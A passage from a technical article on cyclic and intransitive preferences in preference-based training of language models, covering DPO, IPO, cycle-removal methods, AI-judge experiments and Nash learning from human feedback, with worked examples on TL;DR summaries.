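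Equal implicit scores fix only the ratios between the summaries' probabilities. Wills and colleagues note that two responses can both lose probability during training even when their ratio moves in the right direction. Likewise, all three summaries in the cycle could become half as probable without changing these ratios, with the lost probability going to other texts.

In the example with majorities of 90%, 60% and 60%, the implicit gaps are 0.83 between A and B and 0.42 between A and C. With β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of A relative to B by about 4,200 and the odds of A relative to C by about 65. A may still not become the most probable summary. If C was 1,000 times as probable as A in the starting model, it will be about 15 times as probable as A after training.

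Labels that form a ranking are a greater danger to DPO than labels that form a cycle. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained DPO on three options, with a uniform starting model and one label per pair. When the labels formed a ranking, DPO learned to always choose the top option, however large β was. A higher β reduces the change in probability needed to produce a given gap in implicit reward, but it cannot stop training from widening that gap indefinitely. If the labels had formed a cycle, the gradients would have cancelled out at the starting model.

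Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model can be more robust here than DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that regularising the reward model keeps its scores from growing as much as the labels would allow, so the penalty on drift still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

### IPO

To address this overfitting, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Let h be the amount by which training has increased the log-probability of the winner relative to the loser:

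h = log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)).

IPO minimises the average of

(h − 1/(2β))².

Each label now sets a finite target of 1/(2β) for h, and the loss rises again if h goes above it. For labels that match the ranking A, B, C, the best fit puts h at 1/(3β) between neighbours and 2/(3β) between A and C. A larger β therefore does keep the summariser closer to its starting point.

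With one label per pair in a cycle, IPO gives the same result as DPO. The three values of h must add up to zero, so they cannot all reach a positive target, and the loss is lowest when each is zero. The relative odds therefore stay as they were in the starting model.

When the majorities are unequal, IPO sets the log-ratio gap between two summaries to the difference in their average win rates against the sampled summaries, divided by β. If a summary's comparison with itself counts as a tie, the win rates in the example are 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B. The gap is then 0.2/β between A and B and 0.1/β between A and C.

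With β = 0.1 and a uniform starting model, a model trained with IPO chooses A 67% of the time, C 24% and B 9%, while one trained with DPO chooses A 98% of the time. Part of the difference arises because IPO weighs the penalty against win rates and DPO weighs it against log-odds, so the same β does not give the same strength of penalty.

IPO avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption but still gives each summary a single number. In the example, it puts A first and cannot represent the 60% preference for C over A. This is less surprising than with DPO, because IPO's stated objective is to maximise the win rate against a fixed set of summaries.

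Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also compared the methods on four options. Three form a cycle, and the fourth beats each of them 75% of the time. With a weak penalty, they report, IPO favoured the fourth option, while DPO favoured one of the three in the cycle, which beats one opponent 99% of the time. If all pairs are sampled equally, the DPO loss alone cannot produce that result. The option DPO favoured wins only 50% of its comparisons on average, so the best fit would also put the fourth option first. The choice of sampled labels or incomplete training may explain the difference.

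### Whether cycles are inevitable

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, asked when a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences. They required only that the response a majority prefers in each pair gets the higher score, not that the scores fit a Bradley–Terry model. Even then, when there are no ties, suitable scores exist only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

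When majority preferences contain no cycle, counting each response's majority wins gives scores that match those preferences, but ordinary training may not find such scores. In the colour example, the majority preferences rank blue first, then red, then green, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks red first.

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. If at least three annotators each draw a ranking at random, the chance of at least one Condorcet cycle among n responses is at least

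1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) attributes this to a growing pool of annotators, but in the theorem it is the number of responses that grows.

The result is plausible because the number of triples rises quickly with the number of summaries. Twenty summaries form 1,140 triples, so if 1% were cyclic, there would be about 11 cycles. But the theorem requires only one cycle, and a single cycle may do little harm. If 20 summaries match a ranking except that the third beats the first, a reward model could still agree with 189 of the 190 majority preferences.

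How often cycles arise depends on how the annotators' rankings vary. In the simplest version of the theorem, every ranking is equally likely, so an annotator is as likely to prefer a garbled summary as a clear one. Liu and colleagues also consider random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of these mixtures produce a cyclic majority.

Their second version, based on the Luce model, allows some responses to be better. Each response has a positive weight λ. An annotator draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then draws a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The chance that this annotator ranks A above B is

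λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B),

which is Bradley–Terry with log λ as the score. A reward model could therefore represent the preferences of the whole population exactly. Cycles arise only because a small panel's votes differ by chance from the population's, or because some responses have equal weights.

For example, if three summaries have Bradley–Terry scores 0.8 apart, a panel of three annotators has about a 2% chance of producing a Condorcet cycle, compared with 5.6% if all rankings are equally likely. A larger panel makes a cycle less likely when the summaries differ in quality. In the theorem, the panel stays fixed while the number of responses grows. Their weights stay within a fixed range, so more and more of them are nearly tied.

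Both versions also assume that annotators draw their rankings independently and that every ranking is possible. Real preferences may have more structure. If annotators disagree only about length, and each prefers summaries closer to their own ideal length, a standard result in voting theory shows that the majority preferences of an odd number of annotators never form a cycle, however many summaries they compare. Cycles are more likely if annotators weigh coverage, accuracy and brevity differently. The theorem therefore shows that cycles can be hard to avoid under certain models of disagreement, but not how common they are among TL;DR annotators.

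### Why reward-based training may still work

In a second paper, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, the same five researchers (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) asked why training with reward models works well in practice if it can violate basic voting principles. They answered that developers usually collect only one label per pair.

Every observed win rate is then either 0% or 100%, so a summary's Borda count is the number of opponents it has beaten. A summary that has beaten all the others gets the highest score. If the labels match a ranking, the scores follow that ranking, although Ford's condition fails and the gaps between them grow without bound. In a three-way cycle, all three summaries get equal scores.

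This result assumes exactly one label on every pair of responses to a prompt, but most TL;DR summaries were compared with only one other. Xiao and colleagues point to OpenAI's later work on following instructions, in which annotators received between four and nine responses to rank. They argue that cycles could arise there, but if each annotator ranked the whole set, the resulting comparisons would contain no cycles.

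The result also concerns the recorded labels, which may not match what most annotators would choose. In the example with majorities of 90%, 60% and 60%, if the developer draws one label for each pair, the labels form a cycle 34% of the time. A beats both others 36% of the time, C 24% and B 6%. A reward model could fit each of these outcomes in the way Xiao and colleagues describe, but it would often be fitting random variation in the labels.

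A reward model that learns general features from many posts also combines labels from similar summaries. If the same three types of summary recur with the same majorities, one label per pair on each post gives the model about the same information as many labels on a single post. Its scores then move towards the average win rates, and it again prefers A.

Reward-based training may succeed for the simpler reason that harmful cycles are rare, as Hui and Berberich's study of web documents suggests. When a cycle comes from near-ties, giving the summaries equal scores does little harm, because annotators would have accepted any of them.

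Xiao and colleagues describe the benefit of one label per pair as largely incidental. For developers who collect more, they propose replacing all the labels on a pair with a single label for the majority's choice. Training then ranks summaries by how many other summaries each one beats in a majority vote, known as the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue beats both of the others and comes first.

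With majorities of 90%, 60% and 60%, the same change leaves one label per pair, and these labels form a cycle, so all three summaries get equal scores. The reward model no longer scores A above C, contrary to the majority's choice, but it also loses the information that nine out of ten annotators prefer A to B.

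## Removing cycles from the data before training

If a wrong label caused a cycle, a developer could delete that label before training and keep the rest. Several methods do this by turning the labels on one text into a directed graph, with a point for each summary and an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. A cycle is a path of arrows that returns to its starting point.

Suppose annotators compare four summaries of a post and give these six labels:

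- A over B and A over C
- B over C and B over D
- C over D
- D over A

The labels contain two cycles of three summaries, one through A, B and D and the other through A, C and D. Both include the label D over A. Deleting that label leaves five that fit the ranking A, B, C, D, while deleting any other single label would leave at least one cycle.

These five labels are the largest set without a cycle, known as the maximum acyclic subgraph. A developer can find it by identifying the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels and deleting those labels. Four summaries have 24 possible rankings and eight have 40,320, so a computer can check them all almost instantly. Sixteen have about 21 trillion, but methods that reuse results for smaller groups can still handle them. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of summaries.

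Most methods therefore use a greedy shortcut from 1993. It moves any summary without a loss to the front of the ranking and any summary without a win to the back. If there are none, it places the summary with the most wins minus losses next from the front, then repeats. In the example, A and B tie at this step. Choosing A leads to the fewest possible deletions, one label, but choosing B deletes two, which is an unnecessary risk with so few summaries.

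### How many errors deletion can remove

Deleting one label from each cycle of three summaries removes few errors, even if errors cause every cycle. Suppose the three summaries have a true ranking and each label is independently wrong 17% of the time. A cycle then has an 83% chance of containing one wrong label and a 17% chance of containing two, for an average of 1.17. A label chosen at random from the cycle is therefore wrong 39% of the time, so a developer who deletes one at random will usually delete a correct label.

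Only 14% of triples are cycles at this error rate, so deleting one label from each cycle would lower the overall noise rate from 17% to about 16%. Deleting all three labels would lower it to about 13%, but would also remove 14% of the data.

Larger graphs give more evidence about which label is wrong. In the four-summary example, the label "D over A" has a 68% chance of being wrong at the same error rate, if all rankings were equally likely beforehand. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated graphs of 8 to 12 responses with error rates from 10% to 30%. On average, 85% of the labels the greedy method deleted were wrong, compared with 20% of all labels. The TL;DR data offer little scope for using larger graphs, because most summaries appear in only one comparison.

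### Tests with AI judges

Liu and colleagues built on these simulations with a method called Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), which removes cycles during reinforcement learning. The model in training writes several responses to a prompt, an AI judge compares every pair, and the greedy method deletes labels until no cycle remains. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining labels. For the four summaries above, the rewards would be 1, 1, −1 and −1 with all six labels, and 2, 1, −1 and −2 after the deletion.

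Liu and colleagues found at least one cycle in 5–9% of the sets of four responses that recent AI judges evaluated, with rates of 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Each set contains four triples, at most two of which can be cycles, so the rate per triple is probably between 1% and 4%, close to the rates Gupta and Kumar found for summaries.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 chat prompts. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, it scored 52.9% with TCR and 51.6% with rewards based on plain win rates. TCR also led by 0.8 to 1.7 points with each of four judge prompts, so the gain is small but fairly consistent.

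It is less clear that the gain comes from removing cycles. Another method in the comparison, HodgeRank, fits scores by least squares and deletes nothing, yet it reached 52.5%. When a judge compares every pair, HodgeRank's scores are proportional to wins minus losses. After the usual rescaling, they should give almost the same rewards as win rates, yet win rates did 0.9 points worse. Much of TCR's lead could therefore also be variation between training runs.

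Hu, Zhang and colleagues presented a second method, Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising (PGED), in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* at the AAAI conference in 2026. PGED first combines the preferences of several judges, weighting each arrow by the number of times the judges preferred that response. A greedy method then tries to eliminate cycles by removing the arrows with the smallest total weight. Cycles are more common in larger sets of responses. With ten responses per problem, GPT-4o produced at least one cycle on 64% of problems in a coding benchmark and 38% in a mathematics benchmark.

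Hu and colleagues used three small judges to choose the best of ten answers by Qwen2-72B. Across five benchmarks of coding, mathematics and general requests, the average score was 57.0 with cycle removal and 54.9 without it. With Qwen2-72B as the only judge, cycle removal raised the average from 53.1 to 55.0. Models fine-tuned on the responses that their method, PGED, ranked first also beat models fine-tuned on randomly chosen responses. But they did not test the same judges without cycle removal in that experiment, so the benefit may come from combining judges rather than from removing cycles.

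*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for cleaning the data used to train AI judges. The method finds groups of responses connected by cycles, ranks the responses within each group by number of wins and deletes the labels that do not fit the ranking. It treats two responses with equal wins as tied and deletes the label between them, so a simple three-way cycle loses all its labels. In the four-summary example, it would keep only A over C, B over C and B over D.

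Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Max to compare responses from 14 models, deleted about 20% of its verdicts, and trained a smaller judge on the rest. The share of responses in intransitive groups fell from 64% to 50%, while deleting a random 20% of verdicts had little effect. This measure makes intransitivity look very common. If seven responses fit a ranking except that the last beats the first, all seven count as intransitive, although only 5 of their 35 triples are cycles.

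Agreement with people rose much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%. The test had only about 650 questions, so this difference could be due to chance. ELSPR also deletes at least one verdict whenever swapping the order of the responses changed the judge's choice, so some of the improvement in consistency may come from removing position effects.

Gupta and Kumar ran the most relevant test, because they used summaries. They compared four AI judges' rankings of eight summarisation systems with human rankings on coherence, removing cycles exactly instead of using a greedy shortcut. Exact removal matched the human rankings better than ranking by win rate did for one judge, worse for another and equally well for the other two. Each difference was equivalent to one pair of systems swapping places.

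Gupta and Kumar conclude that the cycles are sparse noise. The result does not establish this, since removing a few genuine cycles would also barely change an overall ranking. None of these experiments removed cycles from human comparisons of summaries and then trained a summariser on the remaining labels.

### Checking labels with people and models

A developer can also look for evidence outside the graph. *Skywork-Reward-V2* collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, mostly for general chat. In the first stage, people verified a small share of the labels, and language models used the verified pairs as examples to label similar ones. The team repeatedly trained a reward model and selected more pairs like those the model got wrong.

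The second stage used no new human labels. One of its filters kept a pair only if the label agreed with a reward model trained on human-verified data, and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage. This filter breaks cycles without searching for them, because labels that all agree with one set of scores cannot form a cycle. The final training set contained 26 million pairs.

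Human checking mattered most in the Skywork team's experiments. In one round, data filtered by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for data filtered by people. Human checking raised the score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had written criteria, search engines and AI assistants.

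The Skywork team also reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added them to the training data, which raised the average score of its 8-billion-parameter model from 85.8 to 88.6. In the TCR experiments, reversing a randomly chosen label in each cycle did not help. The difference makes sense because a label in a three-way cycle is still more likely to be right than wrong, whereas Skywork reversed labels that other evidence contradicted.

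### Preventing cycles during collection

Asking annotators for a ranking rules out cycles from the start, but AI judges seem to rank answers less well than they compare pairs. In the TCR experiments, rewards from rankings gave an Arena-Hard score of 49.4%, compared with 51.6% for pairwise win rates. Qwen2-72B also chose slightly worse answers in the PGED experiments when it saw all ten at once, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the length of the input. Length should be less of a problem for people ranking four TL;DR summaries of a line or two. A ranking would still hide a cycle in an annotator's preferences, because the annotator would have to give up one of those preferences to produce it.

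Allowing ties reduces cycles in AI judgements as well as human ones. When Liu and colleagues told an AI judge to call a tie whenever it was in doubt, the share of sets with cycles fell from 6.7% to 2.3%. The judge's measured accuracy also fell, from 85.7% to 76.8%, but the published procedure appears to count ties as mistakes. Models trained with this more cautious judge did slightly better on Arena-Hard, so the extra ties probably did no harm.

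However, ties can themselves violate transitivity, as in Hui and Berberich's study. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), earlier work traced 85–90% of AI judges' transitivity violations to ties. In the ELSPR experiments, allowing ties raised Qwen2.5-Max's average intransitivity from 68% to 77%.

These violations are much less of a problem for a reward model than cycles. Suppose A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. If the developer counts each tie as half a win for both summaries, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A scores 0.76 above B and B 0.76 above C. The reward model turns the ties into modest preferences but still ranks A above C, as the annotator did.

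A developer can also collect more labels on the pairs in a cycle. With a 17% error rate, each label in a three-way cycle has a 39% chance of being wrong. That chance rises to 76% if a second annotator disagrees with the label and falls to 12% if they agree. Relabelling only the pairs in cycles would take about 42 extra labels per 100 triples, compared with 300 for relabelling every pair. But it would miss most errors, because two-thirds of the triples with a wrong label do not form a cycle.

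More labels per pair make it easier to recover a ranking if one exists. Hu and colleagues prove that the chance of failing to recover it falls exponentially with the number of independent judges, provided each is right more than half the time. For four summaries and a 17% error rate, their formula requires about 100 judges to guarantee a 95% chance of doing so. By direct calculation, majority votes among 11 judges would get all six pairs right about 97% of the time. Neither calculation applies if the judges share a bias or if there is no true ranking.

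*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) suggests rewording each prompt for AI judges and filtering out inconsistent results before ranking. This can expose verdicts that depend on the wording, but it cannot show which preference is wrong when several stay the same across rewordings.

### When no label is wrong

Suppose an annotator always chooses the summary that is better on two of three criteria, as in the earlier example with coverage, accuracy and brevity. They prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time. Deleting any one of these labels leaves a ranking:

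| Deleted label | Remaining ranking | Criterion that gives this ranking |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | Coverage |
| A over B | B, C, A | Accuracy |
| B over C | C, A, B | Brevity |

Each option deletes one label, so the graph gives no basis for choosing among them. The result may depend on an arbitrary detail, such as the order in which the software stores the summaries. Asking the same annotator again would not help, because they would repeat all three choices.

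If the cycle comes from one annotator who weighs all three criteria, deleting any one label leaves the ranking that a single criterion would give, which the annotator does not hold. If it comes from three annotators who each care about one criterion, the remaining ranking belongs to one of them, and the other two would still disagree with its order for the pair whose label the developer deleted.

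Deletion also changes what the reward model learns. Training on the full cycle gives the three summaries equal scores. If the developer deletes the preference for C over A, training instead pushes A's score above B's and B's above C's. The largest gap is then between A and C, with A scored higher, although the annotator preferred C every time they compared the two.

Vote counts can help break a cycle when some majorities are larger than others. If annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time but B to C and C to A only 60% of the time, a method that weights preferences by votes will keep the preference for A over B. It still has to choose between the rankings A > B > C and C > A > B, which contradict the same number of votes.

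Some of the cycles these methods remove may be genuine. Liu and colleagues warn that TCR may delete valid preferences when responses are better on different criteria. Yu and colleagues describe a cycle among three answers that differ in rigour, vividness and richness, but ELSPR would still delete all three labels. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* deliberately builds such cycles from UltraFeedback ratings, with each response beating another on a different criterion.

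There is also some evidence that pooled human preferences contain more than one ranking. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture model to people's answers to moral dilemmas about self-driving cars and estimated that the answers contained the equivalent of about 2.6 equally common rankings. Deleting labels until only one ranking remained would hide this variation. However, the dilemmas were not about summaries, and the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about random choices.

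The harm from deleting a genuine preference depends on where the cycle falls in the ranking. If a fourth summary beats A, B and C, it stays in first place whichever label the developer deletes, so the choice matters little if only the best summary is needed. If the cycle contains the three best summaries, the deletion determines which one the summariser learns to prefer.

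## Training objectives that allow cyclic preferences

A developer who thinks a cycle reflects real preferences can keep all three labels and change the training method. The developer replaces the reward model with a general preference model, which takes two summaries and predicts the winner. Since there is no longer a score to maximise, the developer trains the summariser to win comparisons. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) set out this approach in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and tested it on the TL;DR data.

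Their preference model is a language model that receives a post, two summaries and an instruction to name the better one. It outputs P(y over y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers summary y to summary y′. They trained it, like a reward model, to maximise the probability of the human labels, but its output does not have to come from the difference between two scores. The model can therefore learn that people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. With enough data, it learns these probabilities no matter which pairs the developer samples most often, whereas a reward model's ranking can change with the sampling.

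### A game between two summarisers

Let a policy be a probability distribution over the summaries of a post. In the game of Munos and colleagues, two policies each draw a summary, and the payoff to each policy is its chance of winning the comparison. The developer looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′).

This is the Nash policy. The game is symmetric, so the Nash policy wins at least half the time against any opponent.

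To find it for the example above, let a, b and c be the probabilities of choosing A, B and C. If a comparison between identical summaries counts as a tie, the win rates against this policy are

A: 0.5a + 0.9b + 0.4c

B: 0.1a + 0.5b + 0.6c

C: 0.6a + 0.4b + 0.5c.

No summary may win more than half the time, and the solution makes all three win exactly half. The first line then gives c = 4b and the third gives a = b. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy chooses A one time in six, B one time in six and C two times in three. With these weights, the win rates are

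A: 0.083 + 0.150 + 0.267 = 0.5

B: 0.017 + 0.083 + 0.400 = 0.5

C: 0.100 + 0.067 + 0.333 = 0.5.

C gets the most weight because it beats A and loses only narrowly to B. If a policy always chose C, an opponent could exploit it by always choosing B, but A beats B so often that choosing A one time in six removes this advantage.

Any single summary does worse in the worst case, because it loses to one of the others at least 60% of the time. Reward-based training without a penalty would still always choose A.

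This guarantee is limited. In this example, the Nash policy only ties with every other policy, including one that picks a summary at random, whereas always choosing A would beat the random policy 60% of the time. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, call the Nash objective "more pessimistic" than reward-based training, because it trains a policy to do well against an adversary. A reader who sees one summary of a post is not an adversary, so a developer might reasonably care more about the average opponent than the worst one.

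The Nash policy can also differ from a policy trained on a reward model when there is no cycle. If a majority prefers one summary to each of the others in pairwise comparisons, the Nash policy always chooses it. In the earlier colour example, it would choose blue, while a reward model would rank red first.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

A preference model is less reliable on summaries unlike those in its training data. Munos and colleagues therefore add a penalty for drift from the starting model π_ref, much like the one in reward-based training. The first player's payoff becomes

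P(π over π′) − τ KL(π, π_ref) + τ KL(π′, π_ref).

KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log(π/π_ref) over summaries drawn from π, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Both players pay for their own drift, so the game stays symmetric. It has exactly one solution, in which each summary's probability is proportional to

π_ref(y) · e^(P(y over π)/τ).

If the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability, the solutions are:

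| Penalty τ | A | B | C | Highest win rate of any summary against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 30% | 34% | 59% (A) |
| 0.1 | 39% | 13% | 48% | 53% (C) |
| 0.008 | 19% | 15% | 66% | 50% (C) |
| None | 17% | 17% | 67% | 50% (all three) |

With a strong penalty, the order follows the average win rates, as it does with a reward model. C overtakes A only when τ falls below about 0.16. If a developer uses a general preference model but keeps a strong penalty, the cycle will therefore have little effect on the summariser.

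### Nash-MD

Self-play, in which the summariser keeps learning to beat its current version, is a simple way to look for the Nash policy. If preferences are cyclic, training can also cycle without converging. When A is common, C gains, then B gains against C, then A gains against B. The average of all past policies may approach the Nash policy, but storing many versions of a large language model is impractical.

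Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that the current policy itself approaches the solution. Each step, with step size η, has three parts:

1. Mix the current policy with the starting model by giving each summary a probability proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Work out each summary's win rate against this mixture.
3. Multiply each summary's probability in the mixture by e^(η × win rate), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

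Suppose all three summaries start with equal probability and η is 1. Their win rates are 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, so the first step moves the policy to 37% for A, 30% for B and 33% for C. A does better than C only while B has more than a sixth of the mixture's probability, so A loses its advantage as B becomes rarer, and C catches up. With τ = 0.1 and a suitably shrinking step size, the policy approaches 39% for A, 13% for B and 48% for C, as in the table.

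Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps the KL divergence from the solution is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound is loose for the small penalties they used. With a penalty of τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the bound is 12.5, which would allow a policy very far from the solution.

A language model can't list every possible summary, so the practical version works with samples. The current summariser writes one summary and the mixture writes another. The preference model then estimates the chance that the first one wins, and training changes the first summary's probability in proportion to

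P(y over y′) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

If the preference model gives the first summary an 80% chance of being preferred, τ is 0.008 and the log-ratio is 10, the result is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.22. This is positive, so the summary becomes more probable. The practical version combines the two models' predictions one token at a time, which differs slightly from the mixture in the theorem. It also takes a single gradient step where the theorem assumes an exact update, so the convergence proof does not cover it.

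### The TL;DR experiments

Munos and colleagues trained preference and reward models with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 TL;DR comparisons. On a test set of high-confidence labels, accuracy peaked at about 0.78 for the preference model and 0.76 for the reward model. They then trained smaller summarisers for 10,000 steps with each approach and had PaLM 2 compare 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies.

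They varied the starting model's weight in the opponent. At a weight of 0, the summariser plays against itself, and at 1, it plays only against the starting model.

| Weight on the starting model | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the reward-trained summariser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
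| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% |

A small weight gave the best results. The summariser trained only against the starting model did worst even against that model, perhaps because it learned to exploit faults in the preference model.

Each win rate has a margin of error of up to 2.3 points, so 51.9% could be a tie. Sampling error alone can't explain the drop from 59.8% to 51.9% and the rise to 56.1%. Either the results are very sensitive to the weight or they vary a lot between training runs. The 59.8% is also the best result among several Nash-MD variants.

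Munos and colleagues say they did not intend to show that one approach is superior. The approaches used different models to judge summaries during training and different penalties, 0.05 for the reward-trained summariser and 0.008 for Nash-MD. An AI judge evaluated the summaries, so the results don't establish that people would prefer those from Nash-MD.

The published win rates contain a cycle. The reward-trained summariser beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat a version of itself that averages its parameters over training 51.2% of the time, and that version beat the reward-trained summariser 51.0% of the time. All three figures are within the margin of error, so the three summarisers may be about equally good.

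Summarisers can form a clear cycle even when nobody's preferences among summaries are cyclic. Munos and colleagues give an example based on unusual dice. Suppose everyone agrees on a ranking of nine summaries, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). One summariser chooses at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine possible comparisons.

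### Cycles or the benefit of seeing both summaries

The preference model's lead of 2 percentage points could come from real cycles, but it could also come from comparing the two summaries directly. If one summary says that the writer's mother left and the other says she died, the preference model can check that detail in the post. A reward model scores each summary without access to the other. Direct comparison could therefore improve accuracy even if every annotator had the same ranking. Zhao and colleagues found a gap of about the same size between their ranking model and their reward model.

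Cycles are hard to detect from accuracy alone. Most TL;DR summaries appear in only one comparison, so some set of scores would match almost every test label. The reward model matches fewer labels because it has to predict scores for new texts. Cycles could still contribute to its errors if they run between types of summary, such as accurate, short and thorough ones, on different posts.

A rough calculation suggests that cycles would not explain the whole gap. If 3.7% of triples were truly cyclic, the rate Hui and Berberich observed for web documents, a reward model would have to get at least one of the three labels wrong in each cyclic triple, or about 1.2% of all labels.

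The win rate of 59.8% is no clearer as evidence, because training for wins and training for a high average score can favour different policies even when preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example of three options scoring 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A policy that chooses the worst option two-thirds of the time and the best one-third of the time averages 0.73. A policy that always chooses the middle option averages 0.69 but wins 50.5% of comparisons against the first. Without restrictions, both objectives would pick the best option every time, but a penalty on drift can prevent this.

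A better test would use several summaries of the same post. A researcher could find triples for which the preference model predicts a cycle and ask new annotators to judge all three pairs. If the annotators reproduced the cycles more often than errors alone would produce them, the model would have learned something a reward model can't represent.

### The General Preference Model

A model that reads summaries in pairs needs 120 inputs to compare every pair among 16 summaries, or 240 if the developer checks both orders. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the General Preference Model (GPM), which needs only 16 inputs. It reads each summary once, together with the post, and represents it as a list of numbers called an embedding.

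In the simplest case, each summary has two numbers. If A is (a₁, a₂) and B is (b₁, b₂), the log-odds that A beats B are

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the order in which a developer enters the summaries has no effect. If the second number is 1 for every summary, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

The formula can also represent the worked example. Take A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 2.20) and C = (0, −0.41). Then

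- s(A, B) = 1 × 2.20 − 0 × (−1) = 2.20, which gives 90%
- s(B, C) = (−1) × (−0.41) − 2.20 × 0 = 0.41, which gives 60%
- s(C, A) = 0 × 0 − (−0.41) × 1 = 0.41, which also gives 60%.

Longer embeddings add up several such terms. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k numbers per response are enough to represent any preferences among k responses. In practice, each embedding has a fixed number of entries and a vector length of 1, and separate scaling factors depend on the prompt. With only two numbers per summary, this restricted version could not fit the worked example, because the preference for A over B is too strong relative to the other two preferences.

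The researchers tested GPM on cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rated responses on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They created the cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair, so one response might beat another on honesty but lose to a third on helpfulness. This produced four sets of 216 to 363 examples. GPM predicted 100% of the labels correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models scored between 50% and 63%.

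This confirms that GPM can represent cycles, but the cycles were artificial, and no person had expressed them as overall preferences. The test pairs also came from the same dataset as the training pairs. If every triple in the data is a cycle, a model that has learned A over B and B over C can correctly predict C over A by assuming that the three form a cycle.

Zhang and colleagues say the reward models behave like random guessers. But if the test includes all three labels from each cycle, no set of scores can match more than 67% of them, so 62% would be close to the limit.

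Zhang and colleagues also argue that cycles can occur without a change of criterion. One of their examples has three answers about an arts centre in Mississippi, with these ratings:

| Answer | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

They suggest that some evaluators would prefer A to B, some B to C and others C to A. They did not ask anyone to make these comparisons, and the ratings don't support the cycle, since C has the highest total and beats B on three of the four qualities. Even if evaluators did differ in this way, that would suggest a cycle in the pooled preferences, not in one person's judgement.

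GPM also did better than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, GPM scored 82.3% and Bradley–Terry 74.9%, but with an 8-billion-parameter model the gap was only 1.3 points. As with the TL;DR gap, GPM's greater flexibility could explain the difference even if the preferences contain no cycles.

Zhang and colleagues then used GPM to train a chat model. With the smaller preference model, the chat model beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 48.3% of the time after three rounds, compared with 44.2% for one trained with a Bradley–Terry model. Its answers were also about 20% longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was lower, at 37.7% compared with 42.2%. Longer answers would be a serious problem for a summariser, since TL;DR reward models already tend to favour length too much.

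The training method general preference optimisation maximises average log-odds instead of the win rate, which changes the solution of the game. Without a penalty, the solution to the worked example would give weights of 13% to A, 13% to B and 73% to C, because log-odds count the 90% preference more heavily than win rates do.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

GPM cannot always represent a summary that beats every member of a cycle. With two numbers per summary, each embedding is a point in the plane, and A beats B if B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A around the origin. Three summaries in a cycle must surround the origin, so a fourth cannot beat them all, because that would require all three to lie within the same half-turn. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that embeddings with more dimensions can represent some of these cases, but that for any fixed number of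 dimensions there is a cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by a single response.

The paper's Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score to the embedding:

log-odds of A over B = (r_A − r_B) + cyclic term.

The scores can rank the fourth summary above the other three while the cyclic term represents the preferences among those three. The model still processes each summary only once.

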